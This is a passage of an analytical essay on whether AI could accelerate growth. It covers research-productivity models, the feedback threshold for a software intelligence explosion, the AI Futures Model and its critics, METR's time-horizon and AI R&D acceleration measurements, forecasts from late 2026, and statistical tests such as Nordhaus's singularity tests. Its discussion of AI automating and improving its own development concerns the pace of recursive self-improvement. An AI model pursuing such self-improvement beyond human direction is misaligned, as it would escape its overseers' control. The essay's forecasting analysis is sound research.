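Research productivity falls in all of the last three columns, even at φ = 0.8, where knowledge greatly helps further research. Chips are close to the φ = 0.8 column. Their research productivity fell by 6.8% a year while density grew by about 35% a year, and the ratio of those rates gives 1 − φ, or about 0.2. Each doubling of density needed only about 14% more researchers than the last, but the total increase in researchers was large because density doubled more than twenty times.

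The whole economy is much closer to the last column. Research productivity fell by 5.1% a year while technology, as economists estimate it, improved by only about 1.6%, which puts φ near −2. By this measure, chips were an unusually easy field, even though Moore's law is the standard example of ideas getting harder to find.

### Falling yields and long-run acceleration

Roodman calls the contradiction between falling research productivity and accelerating growth "somewhat more apparent than real", because total output depends on how much research people do as well as on how much each researcher achieves.

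Suppose φ is zero and the number of researchers rises with the square of the level of technology. When technology doubles, each researcher adds half as much to it in percentage terms, but there are four times as many researchers, so the growth rate doubles. In general, growth accelerates whenever L^λ rises faster than A^(1−φ). Kremer's loop between people and ideas could meet this condition before the demographic transition. In Roodman's model, the feedback from output to every input can outweigh falling returns to research.

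The argument is sound, so Bloom's results alone can't refute ten thousand years of acceleration. They do indicate how demanding the condition for acceleration has become. With φ at −2, research effort must rise more than eightfold every time technology doubles. American research effort has grown by a little over 4% a year since the 1930s, enough to sustain technology growth of about 1.4% a year. Doubling that to 2.8% would require research effort to grow by more than 8% a year for as long as the faster growth lasted.

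### If the number of researchers stops growing

Price's limit on the number of scientists matters here, because a constant L has a definite result in Jones's equation. If growth starts at g₀, then after t years it is

g₀/(1 + (1 − φ)g₀t)

With φ below 1, progress never stops, but its percentage rate falls towards zero. The table again starts at 2% a year.

| φ | Growth after 50 years | Growth after 100 years | Level of technology after 100 years |
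|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 7.4 |
| 0.8 | 1.7% | 1.4% | 5.4 |
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.7% | 3.0 |
| −2 | 0.5% | 0.3% | 1.9 |

A fixed number of researchers could produce accelerating growth only if φ were above 1, in which case the equation becomes hyperbolic and has a finite-time singularity. The estimates of φ for chips and for the economy are both below 1.

A shrinking research workforce would be worse. If φ is zero and the number of researchers falls by 1% a year, technology approaches a ceiling at three times its starting level. If the number of researchers stayed constant, technology would reach that level after a century and keep rising.

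The number of researchers can keep growing for some time without population growth, because countries can move more of their people into research. China did this, raising its share of world R&D spending from 5% in 2000 to 30% in 2024, according to NCSES. South Korea already spends 5.1% of its GDP on R&D, compared with 3.4% in the United States, and India has room to follow China. But each country can make this shift only once, and after that the number of human researchers can grow no faster than the population, unless machines can also do the research.

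## Models in which AI takes over research

If machines can do research, the supply of researchers no longer depends on population. A company can run as many copies of an AI system as its chips allow, and better software lets the same chips run more copies. Better technology then increases the number of researchers, much as it once increased the population in Kremer's loop. Most models of this process deal with research on AI itself, where results feed back into further research soonest. Measurements from autumn 2026 suggest that this feedback has begun at one leading company, but forecasters still dispute whether it can sustain itself.

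### The feedback threshold

Let A in Jones's idea equation stand for the efficiency of AI software, and set λ to 1, so that researchers don't repeat each other's work:

dA/dt = δLA^φ

Gathering the A terms and integrating shows how software improves with cumulative research effort, meaning all the researcher-years spent so far. If φ is below 1 and the starting level was negligible,

A ∝ (cumulative effort)^r, where r = 1/(1 − φ)

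Each doubling of cumulative effort therefore multiplies A by 2^r.

Now let AI do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers on those chips, so L = kA, where k is a constant, and

dA/dt = δkA^(1+φ)

This is the hyperbola with B = φ. Growth speeds up by itself when φ is above zero, or equivalently when r is above 1, which means that each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubles the effective research workforce. Suppose the work so far took 1,000 researcher-years. Doubling the total takes another 1,000, doubling it again takes 2,000, and the next doubling takes 4,000. Each doubling requires twice as much work as the last, so it takes less time only if the workforce has more than doubled in the meantime.

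With a fixed number of human researchers, φ had to be above 1 for growth to accelerate. The table compares two cases in which the first doubling of software takes six months. A doubling of effort multiplies the workforce by 2.8 when φ is 1/3, but by only 1.7 when φ is −1/3.

| | Above the threshold (r = 1.5) | Below the threshold (r = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling of software efficiency | 6 months | 6 months |
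| Second | 4.8 months | 7.6 months |
| Third | 3.8 months | 9.5 months |
| Tenth | 3 weeks | 4 years |
| Time to a thousandfold improvement | 2.2 years | 17.5 years |

Above the threshold, all the doublings occur within 29 months, after which the equation gives no value. Real software would reach some limit of efficiency before then. Below the threshold, AI researchers still achieve a thousandfold improvement, but each doubling takes longer than the one before.

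The earlier estimates of φ put chips far above this threshold (r of about 5) and the American economy far below it (r of about one-third). Neither figure shows whether AI software is above the threshold. The assumption that the workforce grows in step with efficiency could also overstate or understate the feedback. Better software may produce smarter researchers as well as more of them, which would strengthen it. But a million copies of one system may all have the same ideas, which would lower λ and therefore r, since r is λ/(1 − φ) in general.

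### From brain comparisons to software feedback

In a 2021 report, Davidson examined whether advanced AI could restore the old feedback loop between output and ideas for the whole economy. In 2023 Davidson built a model that projected dates for AI progress. Davidson used comparisons with the brain to estimate the computing power needed to train an AI with human-level abilities, then split research on chips and software into many tasks. In the model, as AI takes over more of these tasks, research speeds up, software improves, and the next system arrives sooner.

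According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Davidson's model originally predicted AGI in 2040. Computing power and software improved faster than Davidson had expected, and updated inputs bring the date forward to the late 2020s or early 2030s. Changing only the inputs moved the date by about a decade, so the model's structure does little to determine it. Epoch AI's GATE model (2025) treats automation in the same way but adds the wider economy, so that the gains from AI feed back into AI development. With its middle settings, it predicts AGI in 2034.

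Also in 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson applied the threshold to software alone. They argued that a "software intelligence explosion" was plausible, meaning that AI could improve its own software faster and faster without extra chips. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, then simulated what would happen after AI had replaced all human AI researchers. They used values of r from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. They estimated a roughly 60% chance that software improvements would produce three years' worth of AI progress in under a year, and about a 20% chance that they would produce ten years' worth.

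A middle value of 1.2 is close to the threshold, which makes it weak support for such a large conclusion. The historical estimates behind it also come from a period when researchers had more chips every year. Some of the progress attributed to research effort may have come from the additional chips, in which case r would be lower if the number of chips were fixed.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. It became widely known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month scenario in which AI automates its own development and becomes superintelligent during 2027. The authors later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their median dates were somewhat later.

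The group's December 2025 model has three stages. In the first, AI learns to do all of a company's coding, a milestone called the Automated Coder. The model extrapolates the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, and adjusts for slower growth in chips and staff and for AI's help with its own development.

The second stage concerns "research taste", the skill of choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results, which a researcher needs in addition to coding. It ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher, which makes all human AI researchers unnecessary. In the third stage, these systems improve themselves until they reach superintelligence or run short of computing power. The outcome depends on whether research taste improves faster than good experiments become harder to find. This is the same feedback threshold as before, with research taste in place of the number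 of researchers.

The model predicted full automation of coding in 2032. With the settings chosen by Eli Lifland, one of its authors, it gave a 26% chance that superintelligence would follow within a year and a 43% chance that it would follow within three. Lifland's own estimates, adjusted for things the model omits, were 30% and 60%. So even people who expected AI to automate coding thought a slow or failed intelligence explosion was quite likely. In August 2026 the group added the time needed to train a new AI before better software can be used, which made the fastest explosions less likely.

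### What could hold the feedback back

AI researchers test most ideas by running experiments on chips, and extra researchers don't bring extra chips with them. Thomas Kwa's model, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), makes this brake easy to see. METR is a non-profit organisation that tests what AI systems can do. In Kwa's equation,

research output = (effective labour)^α × (computing power)^ζ

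The two exponents add up to between 0.8 and 1, and labour accounts for only 12% to 35% of that sum, so α is around 0.2.

Kwa also assumes that some tasks always need people. If AI does a share f of the tasks almost instantly, and people move to the rest, effective labour rises by a factor of 1/(1 − f). Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. With α at 0.2 and computing power held constant, the two brakes together have a large effect:

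| Share of research tasks automated | Effective labour | Speed of research |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 1.15 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 1.6 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 2.5 times |

In the threshold, α takes the place of λ. With α at 0.2, φ must be above 0.8 for the feedback to sustain itself, but Kwa considers values of φ from 0 to 0.7. Kwa's model also makes each further increase in automation harder to achieve, which keeps the feedback below the threshold for every combination of its settings.

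Yet the typical simulation reaches 99% automation of AI research in 2032, and most produce 300 to 3,000 times today's research output by 2035. Much of this progress comes from growing supplies of chips and staff. Kwa assumes that computing power rises 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly after that. Raising the difficulty of software progress close to the top of its range (φ of 0.1) delays 99% automation only to 2034. AI could therefore automate most AI research without crossing the threshold, though the threshold still matters for whether progress explodes.

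The growth in chips may not last, because factories, power supply and investment can't expand 2.6-fold a year for long. Faster AI research could help by designing better chips, but new chip plants take years to build, and production has longer lead times than software. Most of these models also largely leave out the need for data. To improve at medicine or management, an AI may have to wait for results from clinics and offices, however quickly it can think.

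Economists often treat labour and computing power as less interchangeable than Kwa does. In Kwa's equation, enough labour could make up for any shortage of computing power. If the two are strict complements, progress can't speed up unless both grow faster. The AI Futures Model falls between these two assumptions but is much closer to Kwa's.

### METR's task-length trend

METR measures the length of a coding task by how long a skilled person needs to do it, and a model's "time horizon" is the length of task that it completes half the time. A five-hour horizon refers to the person's time, and the AI can finish much sooner. In March 2025 METR reported that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

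Growth then appeared to speed up. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) cut their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5, citing a revised version of METR's test and results from new models. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who now works at METR, recounts guessing in January 2026 that the best horizon would rise from five hours to about 24 by the end of the year. Within weeks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 12 hours.

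The 95% interval for that score ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. It was this wide because METR had very few long tasks, had only guessed how long people would need for many of them, and the model could already do most of the test. This uncertainty matters less for forecasts than uncertainty about the trend. A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 7.4 doublings from 12 hours. At four months per doubling, the horizon reaches a working year in the summer of 2028, and at seven months in mid-2030. Starting from either end of the interval moves the 2028 date by less than a year.

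METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), covers public models and adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that models do worse where success depends on judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

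These results matter for research taste. Developers can train an AI on coding and mathematics by rewarding answers that a computer has verified. They have no such check for whether a research direction is promising, which may take months to find out. A trend in coding tasks could therefore continue exactly as predicted and still give the wrong date for the arrival of an AI that can do research.

### The dispute over the curve

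The model behind *AI 2027* assigns about 40% probability each to exponential and super-exponential growth in time horizons. In the super-exponential version, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so if the first takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings would take 45 months in total.

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of this model. One objection was that the curve had little support in the data. Titotal fitted two super-exponential curves with three adjustable numbers each, and both followed METR's results closely. By 2030, one curve reached an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of only a few months.

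The forecast depends heavily on whether each doubling is assumed to take less time than the last. The model starts with a horizon of 15 minutes, and Lifland had used a horizon of ten working years as the requirement for a superhuman coder. At a steady 4.5 months per doubling, AI would reach that target in about six years. If each doubling were 10% shorter than the last, it would take about three. Starting from one-second tasks instead would add three and a half years to the steady forecast but only five months to the one with shrinking doubling times. The date in the second forecast therefore depends much more on the assumed formula than on what AI can do at the start.

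Titotal also objected that the model allowed for no uncertainty in the starting horizon, that parts of the published description didn't match the code, and that the forecasters' targets ranged from six weeks of work to ten years. Lifland checked the critique for errors before publication, accepted some of it and agreed to change the description, but disagreed about method.

The AI Futures Project still defended a super-exponential trend. It argued that AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length, which would make the horizon infinite, so the curve must bend upwards at some stage. The argument is reasonable, but it doesn't show when the bend begins. It also implies that ordinary, steady improvement could produce an infinite horizon, because the measure has no finite value once AI outperforms people at every task length.

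The group's December 2025 model moved its forecast for full automation of coding three to five years later, mainly because the group had overestimated how much AI would speed up research before then. Kwa found that changing the setting for super-exponential growth could still move the date from 2028 to 2049. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) then acknowledged "huge weaknesses" in relying on time horizons, including strong disagreement about the curve.

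Instead, they preferred to use coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 in August 2026, that the part above 1 was doubling every five months, and that full automation would mean an uplift of 20. Those estimates put full automation in May 2028. If uplift in August 2026 were 4, the date would be September 2027, and if it were only 1.2, about May 2029. This method is much less sensitive to its inputs than the old one, but the estimated growth rate comes largely from surveys of Anthropic's staff.

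The scenario's shorter-term predictions were more accurate than this dispute might suggest. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measured progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. They revised the figure to about 75% in July and to 70% to 90% by August.

### Has AI research sped up?

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests into one score, so researchers can compare models evaluated on different tests. Epoch AI found that the best scores rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. In autumn 2026, METR used Anthropic's version of the index to look for a further speed-up.

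METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and saw internal data on unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and that date, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier models scored too low or because rivals tune theirs more closely to the tests.

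METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. The public can't fully check that judgement. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR's staff found most informative, and that much of this evidence was open to more than one interpretation. Unreleased models also affect what the public figures show. With released models alone, one could still argue for a single jump followed by the old rate of progress, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

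Other measurements look wildly inconsistent until one separates the speed of coding from the speed of progress.

| What sped up | Estimated factor |
|---|---|
| Programmers in a METR study, reported February 2026 | 1.04 to 1.2 |
| Coding, by Anthropic staff's own estimates, April 2026 | 4 |
| All AI research labour, estimated by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt | 1.7 |
| Anthropic's progress on the index, from all causes | 1.9 |
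| Progress on the index across all developers | 1.4 |

The first figure is probably too low, because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The survey figure is probably too high. METR (2026), reviewing an earlier Anthropic report, criticised the company's survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and noted that people are bad at judging their own speed-up. Kwa also points out that faster coding can raise output only so far if other work is a strict bottleneck. If that other work takes half of everyone's time, even instant coding can only double output.

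Companies' figures on AI use have the same weakness as evidence of research speed. Patel (2026) reports in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that Claude "led" more than 26% of Anthropic's AI research work in August, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the top tenth of AI users among researchers went from about $1,000 of AI coding a day to over $7,000 within a summer. These figures show that researchers rely on AI far more than they did, but greater spending on AI need not produce a proportional increase in what they learn.

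The AI Futures Project calculated that METR's estimates imply a 1.7-fold speed-up in progress due to AI alone. This would require effective labour to rise by much more than 1.7-fold. It would have to rise 14-fold if labour's exponent is 0.2, as in the table of automated tasks, or between four- and fivefold if the exponent is 0.35, the top of Kwa's range. The lower figure is close to what Anthropic's staff reported for coding. So if METR is right about the role of AI, either labour matters more than most of these models assume, or AI already does far more of the research than the surveys imply.

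Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, draws at least part of the first conclusion. Davidson argues that if extra labour has roughly doubled the pace of progress without a matching acceleration in computing power, chips can't be as strict a bottleneck as some economists believed, though they could become one later. Davidson considers a self-sustaining explosion more likely than before but far from certain. Even without an explosion, Davidson expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times faster, which is about the figure in the last row of the automation table.

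That argument depends on which kind of computing power METR ruled out as the cause of the acceleration. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident faster growth in training compute didn't explain it. Companies also use chips for experiments, and Tadepalli (2026) considers growth in experiment compute a likely cause in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*. If Tadepalli is right, the last year's acceleration is weaker evidence that AI labour can replace chips, and the fixed-chip threshold remains largely untested.

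### Forecasts in late 2026

METR's report changed the AI Futures Project's forecast dates more than any other evidence did. The milestones differ slightly from row to row, and a Superhuman AI Researcher is harder to build than an Automated Coder.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025, model | Superhuman coder | 2027 to 2028 |
| December 2025, model | Automated Coder | 2032 |
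| April 2026, Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | mid-2028 |
| August 2026, Kokotajlo, Halstead, Lifland | Automated Coder | November 2027, January 2029, January 2030 |
| November 2026, all authors | Superhuman AI Researcher | probably 2027 |

In the November forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) also put the chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%. They assume that nobody deliberately slows development, though they urge companies and governments to slow it.

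They acknowledged that METR's result fitted their model badly. Three months earlier, even the model's most aggressive version had given less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. They then kept only the simulations that had produced such a speed-up, and those typically reach a Superhuman AI Researcher in February 2027. This is the right procedure if the model is sound and an unlikely setting happened to be true. But such an improbable result is also a reason to think that the model is wrong, in which case the few simulations that match it deserve no special trust.

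In the typical surviving simulation, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with the experience of METR's staff, who found none of the AI-designed tests useful. Their finding covers only public models and one kind of research design, so it doesn't rule out better taste in unreleased systems, but it is the most direct evidence available.

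The group's simpler extrapolations give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. They agree fairly well, partly because they share evidence. Several rely on Anthropic's index scores, its staff surveys or its own account of how much work AI leads.

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a popular podcast, wrote on 13 November that his views had changed a great deal over the previous three months. Earlier in the year he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

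Patel's main reason is AI's progress in mathematics, from high-school competitions to a Millennium Prize problem in about two years. Critics reply that AI has solved other people's problems without posing deep ones of its own. Patel answers that AI research depends less on posing deep new problems. Mathematicians want understanding, but an AI company mainly wants a method that makes training cheaper or models better, and it can measure whether one works. He adds that most of the ideas behind the transformer, the design used in today's language models, existed before anyone combined them in 2017.

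The comparison is persuasive for small improvements to training but weaker for experiments that need a large share of a company's chips, since checking a mathematical proof takes few resources by comparison. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel also maintains his older objection that models lack basic learning abilities and that this holds them back at work.

Ege Erdil, a researcher who has long expected slower change, debated Kokotajlo two weeks later. Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50% (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

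| Forecaster or model | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | One in three for superintelligence within a year |
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI Researcher probably in 2027 |
| Patel | AI equal to the best experts in every field by 2030 |
| Kwa's model | 99% of AI research automated in 2032 |
| GATE | AGI in 2034 |
| Erdil | Full automation in 2040 |

Christiano's estimate, which Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, assumes that development continues without a slowdown. The two models were finished before METR's report, so part of the gap in dates reflects their older evidence. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results and found that expert forecasters, AI researchers and the public had all expected slower progress than occurred.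 Company leaders were the only group that was mostly too optimistic, and the error was slight. That record favours the earlier dates for tasks like those already measured, but it doesn't cover the step from AI research to everything else.

That step accounts for much of the remaining disagreement. The AI Futures Project treats AI that can do any expert's work as one more milestone that superhuman AI researchers will reach through better research. Tadepalli objects that METR measured only progress in AI research, and that other fields may require data that no amount of research at an AI company can supply. Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu had made a broader version of this argument in *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* (2025). They compared AI to the Industrial Revolution, which needed changes in farming, transport, law and finance as well as more horsepower. In their view, very clever AI would be one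 of many changes needed for a similar transformation.

The two sides expect very different things from the coming year. Kokotajlo predicts superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil predicts AI that can beat any video game sold on Steam and robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

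## Whether these models can be tested

Kokotajlo's forecast of superintelligence in 2027 will soon prove right or wrong. The dates of most other forecasts in this literature have either passed or are decades away. The table gives one leading prediction from each family of models.

| Family | Variable | Form of curve | Dated prediction | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World population | Number of people | Hyperbola | Infinite on 13 November 2026 | Failed |
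| World output | GWP | Hyperbola with random shocks | Explosion around 2047 | Open, with output below the median path |
| Growth modes | World product | Successive exponentials | A much faster mode within about a century | Open, with growth since 2000 below forecast |
| Milestones | Gaps between major events | Hyperbola or bell-shaped curve | Singularity in 2029, or a new milestone around 2033 | Disputed, because it depends on what counts as a milestone |
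| Technology performance | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Double exponential | Equal to a human brain in 2023 | Missed, about eight years behind |
| Output of science | Papers and scientists | Exponential, then logistic | Saturation in leading countries between 1980 and 1995 | Partly right, but decades too early |
| AI research | Pace of AI progress | Hyperbola above a feedback threshold | Superhuman AI Researcher probably in 2027 | Open, with a speed-up measured at one company |

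The forecasts for population, computing and science have all passed their predicted dates, and none came true on time. That is a poor record, but these forecasts were definite enough to fail. For several of the other forecasts, it is hard to say what result would count against them.

### Why a close fit is weak evidence

Different equations often fit the same data equally well. When Nagy and colleagues fitted four curves to each of their technology series, the curves lay close together over the years with data but diverged wildly afterwards. They called goodness of fit alone "a dangerous criterion" for choosing among them. They also penalized extra parameters, requiring each one to make a series of 30 records about five and a half times as probable, but this didn't settle the choice.

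A worse problem arises when someone publishes a curve without describing its errors. Suppose the model is

y = f(t) + e

where f is the proposed curve and e is whatever it leaves unexplained. If nobody specifies how e behaves, no data can count against f, because e absorbs every discrepancy. Roodman points out that earlier fits to long-run population and output typically came without standard errors. In his exchange with Garfinkel, he added that on those terms f could be the outline of the Manhattan skyline and would still fit.

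The solution is to state beforehand what the errors should look like. A common assumption is that each error is independent of the others and equally likely to be high or low. Suppose someone fits world population with an S-curve that levels off in 1950. Because the population kept growing, every later error is positive and larger than the last, which would almost never happen with independent errors. Stating the error process also lets researchers calculate how probable the data are under each of two rival curves, instead of comparing the curves by eye.

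Roodman's own model does badly on this kind of check, because its errors since 1990 all fall on the same side. But the check is possible only because he specified how large and persistent the errors should be. Hanson didn't do this for his growth modes, so they can't fail in the same way. A model with specified errors can still be hard to test. Roodman's model allows for shocks so large that even the weak growth since 2019 is only mildly surprising.

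Better statistics also can't increase the number of histories available for testing the models. Hanson's forecast of a new economic mode depends on two earlier jumps between modes. Kremer's isolated landmasses come closest to repeated runs of history, but there are only five.

Forecasters have also decided after the event what counts as success. Modis added AI to his milestones once it had arrived, and Kurzweil counted phones clipped to clothes as computers embedded in clothing. Neither decision was absurd, but a critic could just as easily have made the opposite one.

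### Evidence that can count against a model

Despite these problems, some of the models have been tested. A hyperbola is in one respect easier to refute than an exponential, because its growth rate has to keep rising. Von Foerster's equation predicted population growth of 14% a year by 2020, but the actual rate was about 1%. Centuries before the date when it predicts an infinite population, the same equation is hard to distinguish from slow exponential growth. These models therefore become testable as their final dates approach. Roodman's has reached that stage, since it already predicts economic growth about twice as fast as the world's actual rate.

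Researchers have also tested some models on past data withheld from the model. Hanson withheld the twentieth century, Roodman withheld each observation in turn, and Farmer and Lafond made thousands of such forecasts for individual technologies. These tests are less demanding than real forecasts because whoever chose the equation had usually seen the later data.

A model may also predict side effects that should be visible long before the predicted date. For example, if an economic explosion is coming, wages, profits, investment and productivity may already be changing.

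### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2021) looked for such side effects in United States data up to about 2015. His model combines labour with information capital (computers, software and similar assets). In his main example, labour is constant and capital becomes 10% more productive every year.

The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms replace labour with capital. An elasticity of 1.25 means that when capital becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages, firms use 1.25% more of it per worker. If the elasticity is above 1, total spending on capital rises as its price falls. Capital's share of income then climbs towards 100%, and economic growth accelerates without limit even though technology keeps improving at the same rate. At exactly 1, growth settles at a constant rate, and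 below 1 it falls back towards the growth rate of labour.

In a simulation with an elasticity of 1.25, growth exceeded the chart's range after about 70 years. Nordhaus defined the singularity as growth above 20% a year and then applied six tests.

**The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour** should be above 1. Nordhaus found that it was close to 1 for the whole economy and couldn't reliably distinguish it from 1. It seemed to be higher for information capital alone, though perhaps not for equipment since 2000. He called the result ambiguous, so the most important number in the model remains unsettled. In *Is Software Eating the World?*, Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) warn that current estimates may mostly reflect the few companies building the leading AI models, which may use labour and capital differently from other companies.

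If the models are right, productivity growth should be rising, but the result of this test was clearly negative. Nordhaus found that growth in output beyond what extra labour and capital explained had peaked in the 1950s and was about 1% a year from 2000 to 2014.

The latest figures are harder to interpret. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports the view that US productivity growth doubled in 2025 as companies began to benefit from earlier investment in AI. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* disputes this, finding that recent growth looks more like the period after the 2009 financial crisis than the late 1990s. After the crisis, productivity rose because employers cut labour faster than output fell. In the late 1990s, output grew by about 5% a year, well above its usual 3%. Productivity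 can rise in both cases, but only faster output growth resembles the start of an explosion.

The models predict that capital's share of income will rise towards 100%. Nordhaus found that it had risen by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000. At that pace it would pass 80% around 2100, and in his simulation growth reached 20% a year when the share passed that level. He counted the rise as a weakly positive result, but noted that economists didn't know why the share was rising and that housing might account for much of it.

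Capital's share of income has kept rising, but Haver Analytics finds no dramatic AI-driven fall in labour's share up to the first quarter of 2026. Its calculation excludes taxes on production and imports from income, because neither workers nor owners of capital receive that money. The official calculation includes these taxes, so the recent surge in customs duties can make labour's share look smaller even if employers haven't replaced any workers.

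Nordhaus expected the ratio of capital to output, with capital adjusted for quality, to rise ever faster. The overall ratio had instead been falling slowly since 1960. The ratio for computers was rising, but its growth slowed from 21% a year in the 1990s to about 6% a year between 2000 and 2012. He therefore scored the test as negative.

The ratio may not have to rise. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* dropped this test because highly automated production might produce more output per unit of capital, which would push the ratio down. Nordhaus's own equations also allow only a limited rise. Once labour hardly matters, output is proportional to quality-adjusted capital, so the ratio levels off.

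The models also predict that information capital's share of all capital will approach 100%. Nordhaus found that information-processing equipment and intellectual property rose from under 5% of private assets in 1960 to about 10% in 2012. The rise is in the predicted direction, but on that trend the share wouldn't reach 80% within a century.

Cloud computing has made this share harder to measure. A hospital that buys its own servers adds to its capital, while one that rents the same computing power may record only a running cost. Bontadini and colleagues argue that national accounts therefore miss some of the AI capital that ordinary businesses use.

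**Hidden productivity growth.** Official statistics might be missing an acceleration that has already begun. Nordhaus reasoned that if businesses were using much better information technology than the figures showed, productivity would grow faster in the industries that used it, and he found no such pattern. Consumers' purchases of information technology are harder to check. They were about 2.5% of the economy, so missing improvements of 10% a year would understate total growth by 0.25 percentage points. (An early draft gives 0.025, apparently a misplaced decimal point.) That would be significant compared with productivity growth of 1%, but far too small to count as an explosion.

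Two tests were weakly positive, three were negative and one was ambiguous. Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was not near, and that even the positive trends put it about a century away or more. An earlier list of tests had included wage growth and the price of capital goods instead of substitution and hidden productivity. Hanson's blog post *Failed Singularity Model* counted four of the original six predictions as rejected. The conclusion stayed the same when the list changed, but the change shows that Nordhaus hadn't settled on the tests before looking at the data.

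### The tests in 2026

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now updates a similar set of 12 indicators every month. The set includes three of Nordhaus's tests, on productivity, capital's share and information capital. Among the others is the real interest rate. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so lenders would demand a higher return. Another indicator measures how much of the money spent on electronics goes to owners of capital instead of workers, counting every stage of the supply chain. If nearly all of it went to owners of capital, machines would be close to producing more machines without human labour.

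For each indicator, the researchers fit a trend with random errors to data up to 2019, typically starting in 1997. They simulate what could have happened if the trend had stopped in 2010. A result above 95% of the simulations counts as strong evidence of transformation, one between the 80th and 95th percentiles as mild evidence, and one in the bottom fifth as contradictory evidence.

On 1 July 2026, two indicators showed strong evidence, four showed mild evidence and six were neutral. The researchers saw "no decisive evidence of transformation". If nothing had changed since 2010, chance alone would put two or three of the 12 in the mild or strong categories, so six is more than expected. But the indicators overlap, and three of them measure information capital in different ways.

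The two strong results are also less striking than they seem. Capital's share of income and the share of business assets held as software and research were both rising long before modern AI. They score highly because the method counts the continuation of an old trend after 2010 as evidence. The results for output and productivity growth, which would both have to rise in any economic explosion, remained neutral.

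Neither Nordhaus's tests nor the Stanford indicators can rule out a sudden change. In *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, an online discussion of Nordhaus's paper, one participant objected that the paper used a small amount of recent data and made strong assumptions about how technology would change. The participant also thought that periods of slow growth tend to persist, and that allowing for this would delay Roodman's explosion by at least 20 to 40 years.

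The tests also assume that the transformation happens gradually, as businesses across the economy replace more and more labour with capital. But an AI company could automate much of its own research before that happened. METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has almost doubled in speed, while the Stanford indicators showed no break in national productivity over the same period. Both findings can be correct, because the indicators can detect a transformation spreading through the economy but may give little warning of one that starts inside a few laboratories.

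An earlier version of the Stanford Digital Economy Lab page warned that its indicators could all be consistent with a take-off without proving that one was coming. For example, a property boom could raise capital's share of income, and heavy government borrowing can raise interest rates.

### Would the pattern have survived a different history?

Some models extrapolate a pattern without explaining what causes it, so they have no obvious side effects to check. Stuart Armstrong, whose volunteers scored Kurzweil's predictions, proposed a thought experiment for these cases and called it counterfactual resiliency. (In a wider study of forecasting, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, developed tools for judging such claims and tried them on five well-known cases.)

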